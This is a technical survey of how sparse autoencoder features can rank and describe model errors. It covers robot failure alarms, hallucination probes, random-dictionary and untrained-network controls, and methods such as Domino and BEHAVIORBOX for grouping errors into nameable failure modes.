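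The task could explain part of the result. The robot failed in 44 of its 50 attempts to put two moka pots on a stove, but in only 10 of its 50 attempts to put a book in a caddy. If a feature only detected the moka-pot task and ranked those attempts at random, its top 30 would contain 26.4 failures on average, with a 3% chance of at least 29. Feature 480's top 30 came from four tasks, so it does more than detect one scene, but all four tasks could be hard. Ranking attempts within each task would show whether the feature predicts failure or only detects hard tasks. It would also show how much of the probe's AUROC of 0.81 comes from detecting the task. The study's baseline can't distinguish between tasks, because it always predicts the more common outcome at that step.

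Duration may also matter. A failed attempt runs to the limit of 520 steps, while a successful one ends early, so a feature has more chances to reach a high average in a failure. Feature 480 typically rises when the robot stalls near an object and then stays high, so it may be detecting a failure that has already begun. Duration can't explain feature 1578, since successes are shorter.

Rogers and colleagues tested whether warnings came in time by restoring saved states of the simulation and letting the robot try again from each. They defined the point of no return as the first restored state where at most 10% of retries succeeded, provided the same was true of every later restored state. An alarm threshold of 0.5 caught 88% of failures before that point, by a median of 190 steps, but also raised false alarms in 64% of successful attempts. Raising the threshold to 0.9 cut false alarms to 14%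 of successful attempts, but also cut the share of failures caught in time to 33%. The researchers did not test an output-only score, PCA or a random dictionary.

**π0.5.** Ahmed and colleagues build their alarm only from features that have earned a name. They begin with a fixed set of concepts, such as "gripper near the bowl", and give a feature a concept's name if two shares are high enough:

- precision, the share of the feature's firings during which the concept is true
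- recall, the share of the concept's occurrences during which the feature fires

The researchers keep a feature's name if it also holds in new attempts. The alarm tracks how often each named feature has been active recently and how often it switches on and off. Its score is a weighted sum, so the researchers can identify which features raised it. For example, if the "gripper closing next" feature is on while the "gripper near the bowl" feature is off, the robot is about to close its gripper too early.

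The AUROC of 0.991 is not comparable with OpenVLA's 0.81, because the two probes learned different tasks. Rogers and colleagues trained theirs to predict the final outcome from any step. For failed attempts, Ahmed and colleagues trained theirs only on steps after the robot had dropped the object for the last time or fallen behind the usual schedule, when the problem should be easier to recognise.

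They also applied the naming rule to individual neurons and to random directions, and no name held for any of them. This is strong evidence that training the dictionary made the features easier to describe. But an alarm can be accurate even if its features have no names, so the naming test can't show that a random dictionary would detect failures less well.

### Correctness in GPT-2

*The Confidence Manifold* finds that single SAE features explain under 6% of the variance in correctness, while linear probes explain at least 35%. This gap is the main evidence for the paper's conclusion that the signal is distributed over many features.

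These figures are also consistent with a short list of features. Seven uncorrelated features that each explained 5.7%, the highest share the study found, would together explain more than 35%. The study compares only single features with a probe that uses the whole activation. Probes trained on the best seven, 20 or 100 features together would show how long the list has to be.

A rough calculation shows how much of the gap could come from the SAE's position in the middle of the network. For equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers, and scores that follow a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, AUROC converts to explained variance through Cohen's d:

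AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and r² = d²/(d² + 4)

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probe's AUROC was 0.704 at the SAE's layer, halfway through the network. This corresponds to a d of 0.76 and about 13% of the variance. On this rough estimate, the best single SAE feature explains almost half as much variance as a probe on the whole activation at the same layer. Even GPT-2's best probe, with an AUROC of 0.80, would explain only about 26%, so the 35% figure may come from a different calculation.

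The study also shows that a probe can predict errors from only a few directions in a model's activations. It used partial least squares (PLS), which picks the directions along which activations covary most with the labels. The first direction runs between the average activation for correct answers and the average for incorrect ones. For GPT-2, a probe on this direction alone had an AUROC of 0.718. Three directions gave 0.758, but 32 gave only 0.621, because with limited labels the later directions mostly fit noise. For all 11 models, the probe did best with between two and eight directions.

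Correctness may be spread over many sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and still occupy very few directions. Partial least squares (PLS) finds those directions because it uses correctness labels, while an SAE learns its dictionary without labels and may not include them. The few directions PLS finds are not necessarily interpretable, though, and the researchers did not identify what each one represents.

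PLS also helped a probe generalize to other question sets. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, did no better than chance on two other question sets when it used Qwen2 7B's whole activation (AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.47). When it used five PLS directions instead, it reached 0.64 and 0.61.

The researchers in this study gave each model questions with prewritten correct and incorrect answers, and the probe had to tell which was which. The labels therefore don't record the models' own errors, and a feature that marks a false statement may not fire when the model is about to make its own mistake.

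The study included several good controls but did not test a random dictionary. A probe given only the answer's length had an AUROC of 0.54. Output scores did badly on the misconceptions, but they were about as good as the internal method on three other question sets. On those sets, the probability Qwen2 7B assigned to an answer being true had an AUROC of 0.925 to 0.952, compared with 0.914 to 0.967 for distance to the two average activations.

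### Choosing features by their effect on the output

RAGLens selects the features that are most informative about the label. *HalluSAE* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) instead selects features that push a language model towards the wrong word. It uses an existing SAE for Gemma 2 9B with 131,072 features, about 30 of which are active at a time. The SAE stays fixed, but selecting the features requires training examples with both the wrong answer and the correct one.

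The first step selects the layers. At each layer, the researchers compute the average feature vector for correct answers, μ, and measure how far every answer lies from it:

E = ‖z − μ‖²

They then take the difference in average E between wrong and correct answers. The range they choose begins at the first layer where this difference grows for three layers in a row and ends where it peaks.

The second step scores the features in those layers. A language model's output layer has a weight vector u_t for each token t, and the dot product of u_t with the final activation gives the token's logit. Feature i adds z_i d_i to the reconstructed activation, where d_i is its direction in the dictionary. Its contribution to the error is therefore

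C_i = z_i d_iᵀ(u_wrong − u_correct)

Suppose z_i = 2, and d_i has a dot product of 0.6 with u_wrong and 0.1 with u_correct. Then C_i = 2 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 1, so the feature raises the wrong token's logit by 1 relative to the correct token's. Chen and colleagues average the magnitude of C_i over the training examples and keep the 100 features with the highest averages.

The last step is to train an L1-penalized logistic probe on these features. The probe uses only the feature values, so the owner can apply it to a new question without knowing the correct answer.

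The contribution score has two weaknesses as a way to find predictors of error. A feature that pushes towards "Sydney" contributes to an error when the question asks for the capital of Australia, but to a correct answer when it asks where the Opera House is. Such a feature can have a large C_i on some training examples and still be a poor predictor of whether the next answer is wrong. The score also counts only the feature's direct path to the output layer, not its effects through later layers. Chen and colleagues describe the selected features as responsible for the errors. A later section discusses this causal claim, which an audit of HalluSAE examines.

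As a control, a researcher can apply the same score to the entries of the activation. Entry k contributes h_k(u_wrong,k − u_correct,k), so the researcher can keep the top 100 entries and train the same L1 probe on them. If that probe ranked errors equally well, the dictionary would not have improved the ranking.

### Training the dictionary on errors

RAGLens and HalluSAE have to work with whatever features the SAE happens to contain. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailSAE*, use labelled errors to change the dictionary. They study CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written class names. Training has three stages:

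1. Train an SAE with 49,152 features on activations from CLIP's second-to-last layer, using the usual reconstruction loss and sparsity penalty. This stage uses no error labels.
2. Freeze the SAE and train a five-layer network, the failure-prediction head. For each image, average every feature over all the image's tokens, keep the 300 largest averages and set the rest to zero. From these values, the head predicts whether CLIP's answer is correct or, if not, which of three types of error it is.
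3. Train the SAE and the head together for five more epochs (passes through the data), with the sum of the losses:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ_i |z_i| + CE

CE is the cross-entropy, which is large when the head gives the true label a low probability. In the third stage, training on it changes the SAE's encoder so that the features better separate errors from correct answers. This affects only the 300 largest features for each image. A feature that responds weakly to a rare failure mode may never be among them, so the labels would not improve it.

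FailSAE reached an AUROC of 0.939 on CIFAR-10, 0.856 on CIFAR-100 and 0.814 on ImageNet. SuperMentor, a rival trained detector, reached 0.917 on CIFAR-10. The test images include ordinary photographs and corrupted and adversarial images. CLIP is more likely to be wrong about an altered image, so a detector could score well partly by detecting the alteration. Results on unaltered photographs alone would show how well FailSAE finds ordinary errors.

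Each image has its own 300 features, so they do not form one short list for the whole dataset. Keeping all 49,152 features lowered the accuracy of the four-way prediction slightly, from 88.1% to 87.7% on CIFAR-10, from 76.8% to 74.5% on CIFAR-100 and from 73.0% to 72.1% on ImageNet.

If researchers train an SAE with error labels, a single feature that predicts errors no longer shows that the model itself had an "error feature", because training may have created it. Suppose a linear probe on the activation h has weights w and offset b. Training could turn one SAE feature into ReLU(wᵀh + b), which would rank every input with a positive score exactly as the probe does. The labels can also shape descriptions of how failures differ from correct answers. Ma and colleagues report that failures go with weaker class-specific features and stronger ambiguous or stylistic ones, but they had trained those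 features to separate failures from correct answers. Repeating the analysis with the SAE from the first stage would show how much of the pattern existed before that training.

A fair control must therefore receive the same labels and have as much capacity to learn from them. Ma and colleagues trained one version directly on CLIP's activations, without an SAE, and it did worst on all three datasets, below even the version that skipped the third stage and whose dictionary was therefore trained without error labels. This favours ordinary SAE features, but the comparison is uneven. For activations with 768 entries, the SAE's encoder has about 38 million weights and applies a ReLU to each token before averaging. A network that takes the activations directly as input has no such layer, so its lower score may have little to do with the dictionary.

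Two further controls would help distinguish between these explanations. One is a layer of the same size, trained on the same labels but without the reconstruction loss or the sparsity penalty. If it did as well as FailSAE, the improvement would come from the extra capacity and the labels. The other control starts the third stage from random directions instead of a trained dictionary, to test whether the first stage contributes anything beyond what can be learned from the labels.

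## Random dictionaries as a control

The studies of RAGLens, OpenVLA and GPT-2 did not test a dictionary with random directions, so they can't show that training the SAE improved the ranking. Building such a dictionary takes little compute. But researchers use "random" for several different controls, and how to interpret a tie between the trained and random dictionaries depends on which control they used.

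### What each control removes

| Control | What is random | What a tie suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Random encoder, with the SAE's width and sparsity | The directions that compute the features | Training the SAE was unnecessary |
| SAE with a frozen random decoder | The directions that rebuild the activation | Learning the decoder was unnecessary |
| SAE trained on an untrained network | The network's weights | What the network learned was unnecessary |
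| Random picks from a trained SAE | The choice of features | The selection rule was unnecessary |
| Random numbers in place of features | All the feature values | The features contain no usable information |

A random encoder is the most direct test of a ranking, because the encoder produces the features used by the probe. In an SAE with a frozen decoder, training still shapes those features.

In the untrained-network control, the researcher keeps the trained model's error labels but computes the features from a copy of the model with random weights. If the ranking is just as good, the features probably reflect something simple about the input, such as which words it contains.

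Xiong and colleagues tested RAGLens's selection rule against random picks, and an audit on multiple-choice questions, covered in a later section, also scores random features. Random numbers are the weakest control. Like shuffled labels, they break every link between features and errors, so they can expose a flaw in the pipeline, but almost any real feature, even input length, could beat them.

### Why a random dictionary can do well

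For any number a, ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, because one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose a dictionary contains a random direction r and its negative. Subtracting one feature from the other gives the plain projection of the activation onto r:

ReLU(rᵀh) − ReLU(−rᵀh) = rᵀh

If the activation has m entries, m random directions are almost certain to be linearly independent. Any set of probe weights w is then a combination of them, w = Σ_i c_i r_i, and

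wᵀh = Σ_i c_i [ReLU(r_iᵀh) − ReLU(−r_iᵀh)]

So a linear probe on the random features can match any linear probe on the raw activation by giving weight c_i to each feature and −c_i to its opposite.

Suppose an activation has two entries and the random directions are r₁ = (1, 0) and r₂ = (0.6, 0.8). A probe that reads only the second entry has the weight vector w = (0, 1), which equals −0.75r₁ + 1.25r₂. For h = (2, −1), the projections onto r₁ and r₂ are 2 and 0.4, and combining them with the same coefficients gives −1.5 + 0.5 = −1, the second entry of h.

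Activations in GPT-2 small have 768 entries, so 1,536 random features in opposite pairs would be enough to copy them exactly. The SAE in the GPT-2 study had 24,576 features. A dictionary of independent random directions won't contain exact opposites, so its copy is only approximate, but it becomes more accurate as the number of directions grows.

When a probe can use every feature, an SAE and a random dictionary may perform equally well because both give the probe access to the whole activation. A tie in this setting is therefore weak evidence about the effect of learning.

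Adding the two features instead of subtracting them gives |rᵀh|. In the earlier two-class example, an SAE could recover the model's confidence through a quantity of this kind, but PCA could not. A random dictionary has the same ReLU as an SAE, so it is a fairer control than PCA in this respect.

The argument also depends on how the researcher pools each feature's values across the tokens of a text. Averaging them preserves the argument, since the difference between two averages is the average difference. The argument fails if the researcher takes the highest value instead, as RAGLens does, because the two maxima can come from different tokens.

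### Small budgets and TopK

The random copy needs many features. Suppose errors depend on one direction in an activation with 2,304 entries, and the activations vary equally in every direction. A random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with that direction. The best of 73,728 random directions would reach only about 0.09 and, as a single feature, would explain less than 1% of the variance, whereas an SAE that happened to learn the right direction would need only one feature.

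Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, which helps the random dictionary. If errors differ from correct cases along a high-variance direction, many random directions will pick up part of that difference.

A TopK cut also limits the dictionary. With 65,536 random directions and k = 24, a direction stays active only if its projection is at least about 3.4 times the typical size. In most opposite pairs, both features are then zero, so their difference no longer gives the projection. Each feature detects only activations that point unusually close to its direction, and the probe can no longer copy a raw-activation probe exactly.

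A comparison with a random dictionary tests the learned directions much better when it is limited to a few features or uses a hard cut. A researcher can run it with one feature, then five, 20, 100 and finally all of them. If the SAE does better with five features but not with all of them, training has concentrated the signal in fewer features without adding to it.

### What to match

The comparison is only fair if the two dictionaries differ in their directions and nothing else. The researcher needs to match:

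- Width. A larger dictionary has more chances to contain a useful direction by luck. In the example with 2,304 entries, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.07 instead of 0.09. Dead features shouldn't count towards the width.
- Sparsity. Both dictionaries should have the same number of active features per activation.
- Firing rate. Equal sparsity fixes only the average. Random directions that happen to lie near the average activation may fire on almost everything, while an SAE can learn an offset that prevents this. Subtracting the average activation first helps, and the researcher can also set each random feature's threshold so that it fires as often as an SAE feature.
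- Number of features kept. The same rule should choose the same number from each dictionary, and neither pool should have gone through an earlier selection.
- Labels and tuning. As in any comparison of bases, both probes need the same labelled examples, split and token pooling, and separately tuned penalties.

A single random dictionary may also do unusually well or badly by chance, so it is better to draw several. If we draw 19 and the SAE beats them all, the formula for shuffled labels gives p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05. This p-value accounts only for variation among the random dictionaries. Training the SAE with several seeds would show how much its own result varies.

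### Frozen SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest set of these comparisons in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They began with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 entries and was the sum of about 20 directions from a set of 3,200. They gave four types of SAE the correct width and sparsity.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which applies the TopK cut to a whole batch of activations at once, learned directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features. Ordinary TopK recovered 99.9% of the features.

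In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times rarer than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right directions. SAEs are also more likely to miss features for rare failure modes, such as one that marks only dogs in snow, than common features, such as one that marks dogs.

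They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, a language model, and compared them with three restricted versions:

- Frozen decoder: the decoder directions are random and never change.
- Soft-frozen decoder: each decoder direction must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.
- Frozen encoder: the encoder directions are random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder.

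The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 active at a time, averaged over three seeds. The accuracy columns measure how well a probe on one or five features recognises concepts such as a text's sentiment or language, and guessing gives 0.50. The editing score measures whether changing the features can alter one fact about a word, such as which country Paris is in, without altering others.

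| Version | Variance explained | Accuracy, one feature | Accuracy, five features | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the restricted versions match trained SAEs, but for each test their summary gives the score of whichever restricted version did best. The frozen decoder scores 0.69 on one-feature accuracy, against 0.72 for the trained SAE, and the soft-frozen decoder scores 0.73 on editing, against 0.72. No single restricted version matches the trained SAE on every test. The accuracy gap is also larger with five features, where the frozen decoder scores 0.80 and the trained SAE 0.85.

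Training can still change the soft-frozen decoder's directions substantially, although Shi and colleagues describe them as barely moving. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has a perpendicular component of length 0.6, which training can point in any perpendicular direction. The vector can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with any feature of the network, compared with 0.09 by chance. Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that a given true direction has a negligible chance of having a cosine of at least 0.8 with any starting direction, but partial alignment is still possible and may be enough to edit a fact. When the decoder directions couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to 0.554.

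In the other two settings, a later layer of Gemma and a layer of Llama 3 8B, the editing test didn't distinguish between the versions. All of them, including the fully trained one, scored between 0.48 and 0.53. The score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5.

Across all settings, the trained SAE was significantly better on variance explained in all 30 comparisons, on one-feature accuracy in 21 of 30, and on editing in 20 of 30. Each version had only three seeds, so the lack of a significant difference is not evidence that two versions are equal. One of the 30 controls failed to train. It explained none of the variance and had an accuracy of exactly 0.50, so outperforming it is uninformative.

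The results on feature readability favour training more than the headline result does. For each version, a language model described 200 features and then used each description to predict which passages activate the feature. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder, but with a frozen encoder only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The frozen-encoder version matters most for describing failure modes, because the encoder determines when a feature fires.

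Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new SAE and comparing them test by test. The one-feature test most resembles ranking errors with a short list. On that test, the frozen decoder scored 3 percentage points below the trained SAE, and the frozen encoder scored 8 points below. A study of errors that omits this control could therefore easily attribute to training a result that random directions would mostly have produced.

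### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network instead of the SAE. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the main control, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations as usual.

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features from each SAE and used them to judge where the features were active. The AUROCs were similar for trained and randomised networks. They were much lower for a third kind of network, in which each word got a new random vector every time it appeared, so the activations held no consistent information about the text.

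A short calculation shows how a random network can produce readable features. Suppose the input to a layer is x = Dz, where z is a list of features of the text, most of them zero. Multiplying x by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The result is a sum of the same few features in new directions, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, and they also suggest that random networks may make activations sparser than the input. They found some support for both explanations in small simulations.

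However, the readability scores did not reflect a difference in the kind of features found. Features in the randomised networks tended to fire on a single token or a handful of tokens at every depth, whereas features in the later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, which suggests that they represented something more abstract.

This matters for failure modes that depend on particular words. In the GPT-2 study, for example, the best feature mainly detected sentences about "the keys". An SAE trained on a randomised GPT-2 would probably also have a feature for "keys", which would lead to the same failure mode, as would a simple list of words. Using an untrained network as a control would show whether the feature depends on anything GPT-2 has learned.

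### Predicting the outcome of clinical trials

*SAE-Audit* (Shen, 2026) compared a trained SAE with a random encoder in a full prediction pipeline. The task was to predict from a clinical trial's written plan whether the trial would finish or stop early. The labels record trial outcomes, not a model's errors, but the method could also rank errors.

The SAE had 65,536 features, computed from a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The random dictionary had the same number of directions, and Shen kept only the 24 most active features on each token in both. This cutoff is essential because the probe uses only whether a feature is present anywhere in the text. About half the random directions have a positive value on any given token, so without the cutoff nearly every one would be present in every text. Shen also tested the 4,096 neurons, keeping the top two per token.

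| Measure | SAE | Random dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy of the probe | 64.8% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Features with a name that identifies them | 46% | 20% | 25% |
| The same, in a harder test | 25% | 4% | 7% |
| Clinical attributes that one feature detects well | 58 of 167 | 19 of 167 | 5 of 167 |

Only the first row measures prediction. In that row, the SAE leads the random dictionary by 1.8 points after rounding, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.9, so the two may be equally accurate.

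The second row measures how easy the features are to name. A language model wrote a name for each feature the probe had selected. A second model was given only the name and had to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. The name counted if the correlation between the second model's choices and the feature's actual activity was at least 0.7. The first test used the passages on which the feature was most active, and the harder test included passages on which it was only weakly active.

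These percentages probably make the SAE look better than it is. The SAE probe seems to have chosen from about 1,500 features that had already passed a similar naming test, while the random probe chose from 38,115 directions that had not. The last row avoids this problem. Experts had marked 167 attributes, such as pregnancy or allergy, in the entry criteria of 1,000 trials. For each attribute, Shen chose the best single feature on half of the trials and measured its F1 score on the other half. An SAE feature scored above 0.5 for three times as many attributes as a random direction.

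A second task, predicting the number of participants, shows the effect of the feature budget. With 107 features each, the SAE probe was off by 363 participants on average and the random probe by 379, hardly better than the 382 from always guessing the median. The interval for the SAE probe's advantage was 2.6 to 28.8 participants. When the random probe could use 408 directions, its error fell to 361, indistinguishable from the SAE probe's. The random dictionary therefore contained about the same information, but the probe needed nearly four times as many features to use it.

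Training made the features easier to name and the list shorter, but it did not clearly improve the best predictions. The comparison used only one SAE and one random dictionary, and the random dictionary lacked the SAE's learned offset.

### Features without a trained probe

Learned directions matter more when there is no probe to recombine them. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026) used SAE features to match items across databases and formal languages, such as the same theorem in two proof-checking programs. They weighted rarer features more heavily and ranked candidates by the cosine between the weighted features, without using labels or training a probe.

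They scored each ranking by its mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match, so a perfect ranking scores 1. The random dictionary had the same width and sparsity as the SAE.

| Task | Random, weighted | SAE, unweighted | SAE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorems, Lean to Metamath | 0.146 | 0.095 | 0.661 |
| Terms, Chinese to English | 0.533 | 0.404 | 0.754 |
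| Categories, NELL to DBpedia | 0.901 | 0.938 | 0.976 |

The weighted SAE beat the weighted random dictionary on every task in the study. Learned directions alone weren't enough, since the unweighted SAE did worse than the weighted random dictionary on the first two tasks in the table. The weighting seems to require features whose rarity is related to their meaning.

This fits the derivation above. A random dictionary can rival an SAE when a probe has enough labels to learn weights that combine the dictionary's features into useful directions. Cosine similarity uses each feature as it is, without learned weights. The same may be true of error scores that use no labelled errors, such as a count of the features that never fired on trusted examples, but Yang and colleagues did not study errors.

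### Random numbers in place of features

In *Encoded but Disconnected*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors of three models that answer questions about images. A classifier sorted each error into one of three types, using 24 features from the logit lens, such as the largest logits at several layers and the gaps between them. It did not have to separate errors from correct answers.

As a check, Zhang replaced the 24 features with random numbers and retrained the classifiers. In all nine comparisons, covering three kinds of classifier on each of three models, accuracy was higher with the real features, by 21.0 to 40.3 percentage points. With logistic regression, for example, accuracy was 59.3% to 72.3% with the real features and 32.0% to 38.3% with random numbers.

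Zhang designed the types in this check to be about equally common, so a classifier trained on noise should have an accuracy of about a third, but one reached 52.0%. This suggests that the types were not equally common or that information leaked between training and test data. The accuracy from always guessing the most common type would have been a better reference.

Another of Zhang's controls, a single feature that records whether the model answered yes or no, was much harder to beat. On a different set of three types, this control was 94.0% accurate for Qwen2.5-VL and 93.0% for InternVL3, compared with 68.0% and 79.7% for the 24 features. The 24 features were more accurate only for LLaVA, at 82.5% against 62.5%. Features can therefore beat noise by a wide margin and still be less accurate than a single value from the output, although this value has an advantage here because the yes-or-no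 answer is part of how Zhang defines the types.

### Reading the results together

A researcher needs both a random dictionary and output-only features as controls, because they test different things. A result should count as a tie only if the interval for the difference rules out any lead the owner would care about. Shen's interval of −1.2 to 4.9 points doesn't meet this standard, because a lead of 4 points could be worth having.

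The answer can also change with the feature budget, so the table applies to one budget at a time.

| SAE against random dictionary | SAE against output-only features | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | Training the dictionary improved the ranking, and the activations supply something the output features lack. |
| Wins | Ties | Training produced better features than chance would, but the owner can get an equally good ranking from the output. The features may still help to describe the errors. |
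| Ties | Wins | The activations are useful, but training the dictionary is not what made them so. A probe on the whole activation may do just as well. |
| Ties | Ties | The ranking gives no reason to use an SAE. Any case for it has to rest on how well its features describe the errors, which needs a separate test. |

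## Grouping errors into failure modes that people can name

An owner who wants to fix a classifier or warn its users needs a description of its errors, such as "dogs in snow", as well as a ranking. The description has to hold for photographs that nobody has checked yet.

### What a group needs besides a high error rate

Most methods begin by finding a group of labelled inputs with a high error rate. To count as a failure mode, the group should also have:

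- Coherence. Its members share something a person can recognise.
- A working description. Someone who has only the description can pick out new members and reject inputs that don't belong.
- A raised error rate on new inputs. The model errs more often than usual on inputs that someone collected using the description alone.

Some researchers measure coherence with a formula. Konforti and colleagues use two scores for each group. Misprediction coherence is

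MC = 1 − H/log L

Here H is the entropy of the model's wrong answers within the group, and L is the number of classes. MC equals 1 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. Semantic compactness is the average cosine similarity between the group's members and its centre. Both scores can be high for a group that isn't a failure mode. CB-SLICE forms groups from errors only, so the groups can't show how often the model is right about similar inputs.

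Suppose the owner has 10,000 labelled photographs, and the classifier gets 1,000 of them wrong. A clustering algorithm finds a group of 40 photographs with 24 errors, an error rate of 60%. All 40 show a cat on a sofa, and the classifier answered "dog" in all 24 errors. The group has a lift of 6, an MC of 1 and an obvious description. The owner then collects 200 new photographs of cats on sofas, and the classifier gets 22 wrong, an error rate of 11%, which is close to the overall rate of 10%.

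The group misled the owner because the algorithm had used the errors to form it. The labelled photographs included 400 of cats on sofas, and the model had misclassified 44 of them. The algorithm put 24 of those errors in the group but only 16 of the 356 correct cases. The 24 errors may share something else, such as dim light, or nothing at all.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, prove a bound that shows how closely a description has to match its group. Let S be the error rate inside a set of inputs minus the error rate outside it. For a group G and a description D,

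S(D) ≥ S(G) − (1 − min(precision, recall)) / min(P(not D), P(not G))

Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that belong to the group, and recall is the share of the group that fits the description. For the cats on sofas, S(G) is 0.50 and recall is 1, but precision is 40/400 = 0.1. The bound subtracts 0.94 from 0.50, so it guarantees nothing. If the description had fitted 40 photographs, 32 of them in the group, precision and recall would both be 0.8. The bound would then subtract 0.20, and the error rate would be at least 30 percentage points higher where the description fits.

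A test of a description also needs inputs that shouldn't match it. When Shen used passages written for a different feature's name, random directions and neurons still passed 36% to 66% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% for SAE features.

*GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether errors become more common as inputs fit a description better. A model that reads images and text scores how well each object fits a description, such as "bicycle lying on the ground", from 0 to 1. The idea is sound, but the main rule for accepting a description is weak. It sorts the objects by score, fits a line to the errors within many small windows, and accepts the description if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. A single window can exceed that threshold by chance, so the rule doesn't establish that errors rise consistently with the score. An alternative version requires a statistically significant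 rank correlation of at least 0.5.

On its own benchmark of object-detection failures, GH-ESD had a precision of 73% among the top ten members of each group, compared with 63% for the best competing method. But every prediction outside the chosen failure modes had been replaced with the correct answer, so the benchmark contains no scattered errors that could mislead a method.

### Domino and planted failure modes

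*Domino* combined grouping and description in a way that influenced many later methods. It represents each image by a vector from CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. It then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each input comes from one of several hidden groups. Fitting maximises

Σ_i log Σ_j P(j) P(v_i | j) P(y_i | j)^γ P(ŷ_i | j)^γ

where v_i is the vector for input i, y_i its correct label, ŷ_i the classifier's answer and j a possible group. The exponent γ controls how much the labels and answers matter. At γ = 0 the model groups images only by their vectors. At a very high γ it groups them mainly by the kind of mistake, such as every dog that the classifier called a wolf, whatever the pictures look like.

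To describe a group, the method averages the group's vectors and subtracts the average vector for its most common class. It then chooses the phrase whose text vector has the highest dot product with the difference. For a group of images of dogs in snow, subtracting the average dog vector should leave a vector that mostly represents snow.

To test the method on known failure modes, the researchers planted them in 1,235 settings covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In some settings, they made one kind of input rare in training. In others, they made a class correlate with an unrelated attribute or gave one kind of input more wrong labels. The method found 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top-ranked phrase named the planted group in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of failure.

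These figures measure how many planted groups the method recovers, not how many of its proposed groups are real. The researchers scored only the best-matching group a method returned, using that group's top ten inputs. A method could therefore return several groups like the cats on sofas without lowering its score, but an owner would have to check each one.

In tests on photographs with simulated classifiers, an average of 57% of the top ten inputs belonged to the planted group when the method used CLIP vectors, 23 points more than when it used activations from an untrained network. With real classifiers, CLIP vectors did no better than vectors from BiT, a model trained only on images, but both did nearly 15 points better than the examined classifier's own activations.

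The weak result for the classifier's own activations matters for SAEs, which researchers often train on the model they are examining. A classifier may fail on a rare kind of dog because its activations barely distinguish that kind from other dogs, in which case another model's activations could give better groups. The gap between the classifier's activations and another model's was much smaller when the researchers had tied the class to an unrelated attribute, because a classifier that relies on the attribute has to represent it. In these settings, simply sorting inputs by their correct and predicted classes beat the mixture model.

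### Reading SAE features one at a time

An SAE feature already defines a group of inputs, those on which it fires, and one input can belong to many groups. SAEfarer, the tool in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, lets users rank features by the classifier's errors on each feature's group. Five PhD students who study interpretability each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a news classifier through an SAE with 6,144 features.

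The students liked the ranking but often had trouble interpreting its results. Some features had high error rates on texts that seemed ambiguous, and the students couldn't tell from the short excerpts whether the classifier or the label was wrong. A group of mislabelled texts can be coherent and have a high error rate even though the classifier is right. Descriptions were also hard to test, because a feature could respond differently to an excerpt once a student had removed it from the surrounding text. The pilot tested whether people could use the tool, but it had no control basis and did not measure whether the students' descriptions predicted errors on new texts.

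Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BEHAVIORBOX*, look for text that one language model predicts better than another. This avoids the need for correct labels, because the next word in the text is the answer. Their method has four steps:

1. Represent each word by 770 numbers. A separate model, Longformer, supplies 768 that reflect the word and its context, and the other two are the probabilities that the compared models gave the word.
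2. Train an SAE with 3,000 features on these vectors, with an average of 50 features active per word.
3. Take up to 50 words that activate each feature most strongly. Keep the feature if the median difference between the two models is above 0.1 in probability or above 1 in log-probability.
4. Ask a language model whether the words form a coherent group and, if so, to describe it. Then check the descriptions by hand.

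The two probabilities would have little influence among 770 numbers, so Tjuatja and Neubig scale them up to account for 70% of the vector's magnitude. This weighting involves the same trade-off as γ in *Domino*. When they tried 90%, the features often grouped words with similar probabilities but unrelated meanings, and 60% of the features were dead.

The method found differences that an average would hide. The chat version of Llama 2 7B predicted the text worse overall than the base version, with a perplexity (a measure of average surprise) of 13.9 compared with 9.9. But the chat version did better on 17 of the 26 features, including one that picked out "were" in hypothetical phrases such as "if you were".

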